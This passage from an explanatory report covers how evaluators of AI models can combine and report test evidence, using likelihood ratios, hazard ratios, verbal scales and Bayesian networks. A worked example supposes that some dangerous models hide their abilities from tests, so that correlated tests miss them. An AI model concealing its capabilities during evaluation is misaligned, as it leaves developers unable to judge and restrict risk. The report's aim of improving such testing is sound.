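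*Honey authenticity*, on laboratory tests for adulterated honey, suggests the simpler approach of including the ratio for only one of two strongly correlated findings. This protects the accused in a dispute over honey. With AI models, it is cautious for negative results but not for positive ones. At a base rate of 0.1% and with L at 100, a developer who counted only one of two positives would release the model. The correct ratio for both positives is 12.7, which raises the odds to 0.0127, enough to justify restricting the model.

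### Other ways to summarise the evidence

An evaluator could report the risk at each score for a named population instead of the ratio. Decision-makers need to know this risk, and reporting it directly is better if it is more stable than the ratio, as it may be when predicting later harm. But this requires a representative sample of the population, which the 100 models in the form are not.

A hazard ratio can enter the decision rule only together with the share of units that test positive. For rare harm, if h is the hazard ratio and p is that share,

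LR+ ≈ h / (ph + 1 − p)

A hazard ratio of 10 gives an LR+ of 3.6 if 20% of units test positive and 1.6 if 60% do. An evaluator who prefers to report a hazard ratio should therefore also publish p, the share of units that test positive.

Words such as "weak" or "strong" are easier to read than numbers, and the external reviewers of DeepMind's safety case used them because their inputs were so subjective. But different scales attach these words to very different ratios. On one statistical scale quoted in *Do evaluative statements in facial identification overstate the strength of the evidence?*, ratios between 30 and 100 are "very strong" evidence. On the forensic scale in *Current state*, "very strong support" begins at 1,000,000. An LR of 64 would therefore be "very strong" on the first scale but far below "strong" on the second. *Quantifying the strength of firearms comparisons based on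 error rate studies* also suggests that examiners' usual phrases may overstate their evidence.

British forensic guidance forbids inferring a number from a verbal label, according to *Current state*. *A Logical Framework for Forensic DNA Interpretation* recommends giving the number first, with the label optional. An evaluator who has counts should follow that order.

Bayesian networks are the most ambitious alternative. A network represents each uncertain quantity, such as a capability or an attacker's skill, as a node. Links between nodes show how the probability of one depends on another. Jackson and colleagues recommend networks for AI cyber risk because they can combine test results with incident data and expert opinion, and update every probability when new evidence arrives.

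Networks still need sensitivities and false-positive rates, the same inputs as a likelihood ratio, but they can also represent why results depend on each other. For example, suppose 20% of dangerous models hide their ability. Tests A and B each flag 10% of these and 97.5% of the other dangerous models, and are otherwise independent. Each test then has a sensitivity of 80%, and test B flags 95% of the dangerous models that test A flagged, as in the table. After two negative results, another test of the same kind would be nearly useless, because about 90% of the dangerous models that passed both would pass it as well. A developer would learn more from a test that models find harder to recognise.

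Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that such networks simplify heavily, often reducing each step of an attack to success or failure. Someone has to keep the numbers and the structure up to date. Industry reports, a major source of data, may exaggerate threats to sell products. The networks are also hard to validate, because no objective data exist on when risk becomes intolerable. A large network can make these guesses hard to see, because it produces a single probability that looks as precise as one based on counts. A developer with one or two tests can do the same calculation by hand, using the reporting form and a short table of base rates. A network becomes worth the effort when several tests share the same weaknesses, or when safeguards and attackers change so often that the developer would have to redo the calculation every few months.
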